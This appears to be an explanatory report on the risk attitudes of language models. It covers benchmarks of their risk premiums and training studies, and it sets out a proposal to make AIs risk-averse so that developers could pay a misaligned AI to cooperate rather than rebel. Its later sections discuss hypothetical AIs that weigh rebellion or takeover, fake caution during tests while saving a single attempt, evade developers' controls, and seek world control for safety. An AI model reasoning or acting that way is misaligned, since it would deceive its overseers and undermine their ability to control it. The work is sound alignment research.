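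Expansion can also be worth a real risk for safety alone. Suppose a civilisation on one planet has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and independent settlements would cut this to 0.01%. If it discounts the future at 1% a year and expects no other benefit, it should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to about 8% to establish them. Without discounting, it should accept a risk of up to 90%, because the settlements would increase its expected lifespan from 1,000 years to 10,000.

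A cautious civilisation would look for a way to settle other planets without that risk, such as sending a small expedition that could fail without endangering anyone at home. It might also wait until the technology was safer, if the yearly danger of waiting was low enough. And it would have to consider whether its colonies would remain friendly. Colonies several light years away would be hard to govern, and after a few thousand years they might become the rivals it had hoped to forestall.

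## Risk attitudes of AI systems trained on human data

Researchers can offer gambles to AI systems trained on human text, which they cannot yet do with emulated minds or distant descendants. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of advice about lotteries, investments and regret. Developers then train them further in post-training, partly on people's judgements of their answers. If either stage passes on human caution, a model's choices between gambles over large sums should reflect it.

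### Risk premiums from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the certainty equivalents of language models at different stakes. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payoff, with equal probability, so a gamble worth $10 million on average paid either $5 million or $15 million. The researchers asked the model to choose between the gamble and each of 41 sure amounts, spread evenly between the two outcomes, and repeated each question 50 times. They took the point at which the model switched as its certainty equivalent. To get a percentage risk premium, they divided the gap between the average payoff and the certainty equivalent by the average payoff.

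For comparison, an agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth values such a gamble at √(0.5 × 1.5), or 87%, of its average payoff, a premium of 13% at every scale. The same agent with γ = 2 values the gamble at 75% of its average, a premium of 25%. The last two columns of the table show the γ that would give a CRRA agent with no other wealth the same premium as each model.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Implied γ at $10 | Implied γ at $10 million |
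|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | near 0 | near 0 |

The four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, as Holt and Laury's human subjects did with real money. The two smaller, open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

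At $10 million, three of the models chose as if γ were above 1, which under CRRA would mean that utility has an upper bound. But the premium can rise with the stakes even when utility has no upper bound, as with logarithmic utility. An agent with logarithmic utility and $50,000 has a premium of almost nothing at $10, about 9% at $100,000 and 13% at $10 million, because the gamble becomes large relative to its wealth.

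The caution at $10 is harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about $1 of average payoff to avoid a gamble between $5 and $15. For concave utility over total wealth to explain that choice in a person with $50,000, γ would have to be about 4,000. As with people who refuse small bets, either something other than the utility of wealth is responsible, or the model's utility depends only on the money in the question.

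### Where the caution might come from

Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise. The models may be reproducing a pattern in their training data, since people also become more cautious when more money is involved. Post-training could also teach them to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences. For this second explanation, Mikaelson and colleagues cite Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, who studied how training a model to be ethical and helpful affects its attitude to risk. Only under the first explanation would the caution come from human writing in general. Neither explains by itself why Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, which also learned from human text and went through post-training, don't show this pattern.

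Newer models are also moving away from human attitudes in some respects. In a separate test, OpenAI's models chose between a sure number of tokens, an invented currency, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's figure counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens, and a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

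Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate each option's average payoff and pick the larger. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason in writing before answering, or when they saw all the sure amounts together, and both conditions make the calculation easier. Calculation would also explain why newer models' answers depend less on the wording of the question. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, as it was more cautious and its answers varied more between contexts. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. Calculation also doesn't fully explain the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral over tokens but had a premium of 8% at $10 million.

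Some models choose more cautiously for people than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 showed smaller differences in the same direction, while GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no reliable difference. A model can evidently learn from its training data that people dislike risk without adopting that attitude in its own choices.

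The researchers then told the models that their final tokens would determine how many extra computer processors an AI received, how strongly its future answers were steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Eight of the nine models reacted, all except GPT-5.6, and 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards caution. These consequences were still hypothetical, so the shifts do not show how a model would behave if it expected to receive the processors.

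In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 100 people on drone navigation, medical triage and investment. They first asked how dangerous a situation seemed and then recorded what the model or person did, which separates tolerance for a risk from failure to notice it. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did. Human populations include both Bankman-Fried and people who would never bet their savings, and a handful of widely used models may not reproduce that variety.

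### What the premiums leave open

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their method does not separate an agent's attitude to risk from the marginal utility of the prize. Someone who prefers a small sure sum to a chance of a much larger one may want certainty, or may have no use for so much money. Human subjects raise the same problem, but they at least need money for expenses such as rent. It is unclear what $10 million would be worth to a language model, so its risk premium is weak evidence about the shape of any utility function it has.

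Some of the models' caution may come from rules. In realistic stories where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, cautious models gave almost the same answers however the researchers reworded the question. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that these models treat the threshold for that consequence as a limit they must not cross. An agent with such a rule could refuse a gamble however large the prize, even if its utility for money were unbounded.

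The tests also used only even odds, so they cannot show whether a model would reject a small chance of an enormous prize. Mikaelson and colleagues single out such gambles as important for safety.

### Thornley and MacAskill's proposal

Claude Opus 5's premium at $10 million suggests a γ of 1.1. A model that had inherited this γ would still give up a good guaranteed payoff for an even chance of a large enough prize. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be far more cautious than this about their own resources. Developers could then pay a misaligned AI, one with goals they did not intend, to cooperate instead of rebelling, as in Shulman's earlier proposal.

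Their main example is a CARA agent with u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and bringing it resources worth W dollars, and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that its developers will pay it x dollars as promised and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It prefers to cooperate when

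0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50·(1 − e^(−0.01W)).

However large W is, the right side is always less than 0.50, because the agent's utility never reaches 1. So cooperation wins for every W if the left side is at least 0.50. Rearranging gives

e^(−0.01x) ≤ 0.01/0.51, or x ≥ 100·ln 51 ≈ $393.18.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough, even against the whole universe. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day.

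More generally, let q be the probability the AI gives to receiving its payment and p the probability it gives to a successful rebellion. The payment that works against any prize is

x ≥ (1/α)·ln[q/(q − p)], provided q is greater than p.

If the AI in the example were 90% confident of payment, an offer of $82 would be enough. If it were only 50.1% confident, just above its 50% chance of success, it would need about $622. The developers' credibility therefore matters more than the size of the prize. If success is at least as likely as payment, no single offer is enough to outweigh every possible prize.

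Much milder risk aversion could also be enough. With α = 0.000001, the agent in the example needs $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be a bargain for the work of a superintelligent system. Too much risk aversion, however, can lead an agent to steal small sums. The agent with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, but one with α = 0.1 would try to steal the $10.

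### Why a ceiling, and why CARA

Thornley and MacAskill want utility to be bounded above because otherwise some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility might start with $10,000, keep that money if its rebellion failed, and have the same beliefs about success and payment. If the prize were Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world, the agent would demand about $610 trillion to cooperate. If it were certain of payment, it would still demand about $3.2 billion, and that amount would rise tenfold with every hundredfold increase in the prize.

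A CRRA utility function with γ above 1 is also bounded above, and it resembles human preferences more closely than CARA does. But an AI with CRRA utility would become more willing to risk any fixed sum as it saved its wages, so it could become more dangerous. With CARA utility, its willingness would stay the same. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this makes CARA a poor description of people, but they consider it a good target for AI.

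CARA is also easier to train than CRRA. To judge whether a CRRA agent has chosen correctly, a developer must know how much wealth the agent thinks it has, what it expects to earn later, and whether it counts money paid to other copies of itself. None of this affects a CARA agent's choice, provided those other sums vary independently of the gamble. The argument that many repetitions should make an agent risk-neutral also fails for CARA agents.

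The simplest ways to train a model's attitude to risk are to reward suitably cautious answers to hypothetical questions, or to describe the desired attitude in the documents developers use to shape its character. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest giving AIs real money or computing time during training. They worry that an AI trained to be cautious only about points might still risk everything for its other goals. Money and computing time are useful for almost any goal, so caution about them should also limit the risks an AI takes for its other goals.

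One version ties payments to the rewards that already guide a model's training. Suppose each unit of reward comes with enough money to raise the agent's utility by 0.1. Under the CARA function with α = 0.01, the first unit comes with about $10.54, the second with $11.78 and the ninth with $69.31, because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Maximising expected reward is then equivalent to maximising the expected utility of money. Developers have to cap the rewards because, in this example, no finite payment could add the 0.1 of utility required for a tenth unit.

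### Training at small stakes and testing at enormous ones

The method depends on caution over small stakes carrying over to very large ones, because developers can offer a model real gambles over a few dollars but cannot safely give it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical choices in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked about prizes so large that the whole test spanned 98 orders of magnitude. In these questions, a "Cooperate" option offered a good chance of a modest gain, and a riskier option offered an astronomical gain.

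Before training, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate only about 2% of the time, which fits its near-neutrality in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests.

| Training method | What it does | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have equally good options | about 70% |
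| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour the cautious answer over the risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Alters the model's internal signals while it answers | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a model to score answers, and it ranked appropriately cautious reasoning above the risk-neutral and over-cautious alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports slightly lower rates for the first three methods, and that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. The training did not significantly harm general knowledge, and the caution partly carried over to choices about processor time, lives saved and money for a user.

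The rise from 2% to 70% is large, and it shows that caution learned over small sums need not disappear at large ones. But a 70% rate is still far too low for a safeguard. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperated 70% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet work consistently enough to rely on.

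### Training a cautious character

A model trained on multiple-choice gambles might learn the format of the questions instead of a preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing the kind of agent they wanted. They wrote short first-person documents with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and specified the CARA function with α = 0.01. One copy of each model had the document in its instructions and acted as a teacher. A second copy answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without the document, and the researchers trained it to respond as the teacher would. They excluded choices between two options with stated numerical probabilities from the questions, so that the main test would be unfamiliar.

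The researchers used two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. In the standard test, the trained Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. The pattern reversed when they changed the format, for example by placing the decision inside a longer task, making the model act through a software tool, or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". Across four such tests of caution, the best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by Zhang and colleagues' methods. On Gemma, these older methods did as well or better.

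When the researchers removed the list of options and asked the models to choose freely how much to risk, those trained with the older methods often repeated the answer format from their training and staked the whole budget on the gamble. A model can therefore score high on the original questions and still behave recklessly in a slightly different situation.

Character training could also produce too much caution. An agent with α = 0.01 should take an even chance of $100 over a sure $37, but decline it for a sure $39. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating, and was too cautious on every question designed to test this boundary. All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards over later ones. Dhoot and colleagues found smaller or less consistent changes in power-seeking and self-preservation, and little change in general ability. Plain descriptions of the agent's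 character worked better than step-by-step rules, and additional worked examples usually made the results worse.

Instructions alone may not reliably change models' risk attitudes. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted utility functions to models' choices and tried to change their risk attitudes. According to an online summary of the paper, prompts and examples moved models in the desired direction, but the effect was unstable and weakened on new questions, and only further training produced a stable change.

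### When rebellion is almost certain to succeed

A sufficiently powerful AI might be 99.99% sure that a rebellion would succeed but only 99.9% sure that its developers would pay what they promised. It would then rebel if it stood to gain enough, whatever the developers offered. Bounded utility would not prevent this, because the AI could reach its maximum utility more reliably by force.

Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but point out that weaker systems would come first. Such a system would have reason to doubt that an escape attempt would succeed, since an apparent opportunity might be a test. Developers could pay it to reveal its real goals or to help make later systems safe. The system could also easily trust the offer of a small wage, because developers can pay it many times and build a record of keeping their word. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum,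 one author was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, and thought the chances somewhat better for less capable systems.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further difficulties with *Risk-Averse AIs*. One suggested that a cautious AI might wait until a takeover became safer, or become so wary that it also refused deals. That reader thought it might be best to have some risk-neutral AIs as well for experiments, and argued that a failed rebellion would convince people of the danger more effectively than a paid confession. An author replied that an AI would rebel only if it had some chance of success, so developers would be accepting a real risk of takeover to get the evidence. The reader agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be preferable overall, but still doubted that training could make seriously misaligned AIs risk-averse. Another reader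 worried that gradual strategies, such as slowly shifting people's values, might carry little risk for the AI.

CARA agents also have no lower limit on their utility, so they can be desperate to avoid disasters. With α = 0.01, an agent would give up a near-certain fortune of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a loss equivalent to $2,000. It might therefore want to control the world for safety. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a modest payment would let the agent soften many disasters, and that the agent values this almost as much as preventing them. This answer depends on the payment being useful in a disaster. In their example, there is a 20% risk of disaster, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of disaster, while cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of a disaster that the payment would not soften, so the agent still cooperates.

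### From answers to conduct

All of these experiments measured what models said they would choose. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict whether a model would cheat on a task or evade its developers' controls. Nobody knows whether real stakes would make models more cautious, as they do people. A model that picks the lottery with the highest average payoff in a quiz might still follow a rule against theft when it has access to a bank account. One that answers cautiously might take a risky shortcut in a long task without treating it as a gamble.

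An AI that understood its training and already wanted vast resources could also fake caution until it had an opportunity to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before a system can do this. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. They also suggest training AIs with prizes below $1,000 and testing them with prizes of up to $100,000. This could expose a system that becomes less cautious as the stakes rise, but an AI that was saving its one attempt for a larger prize would have strong reason to keep faking caution during the tests.
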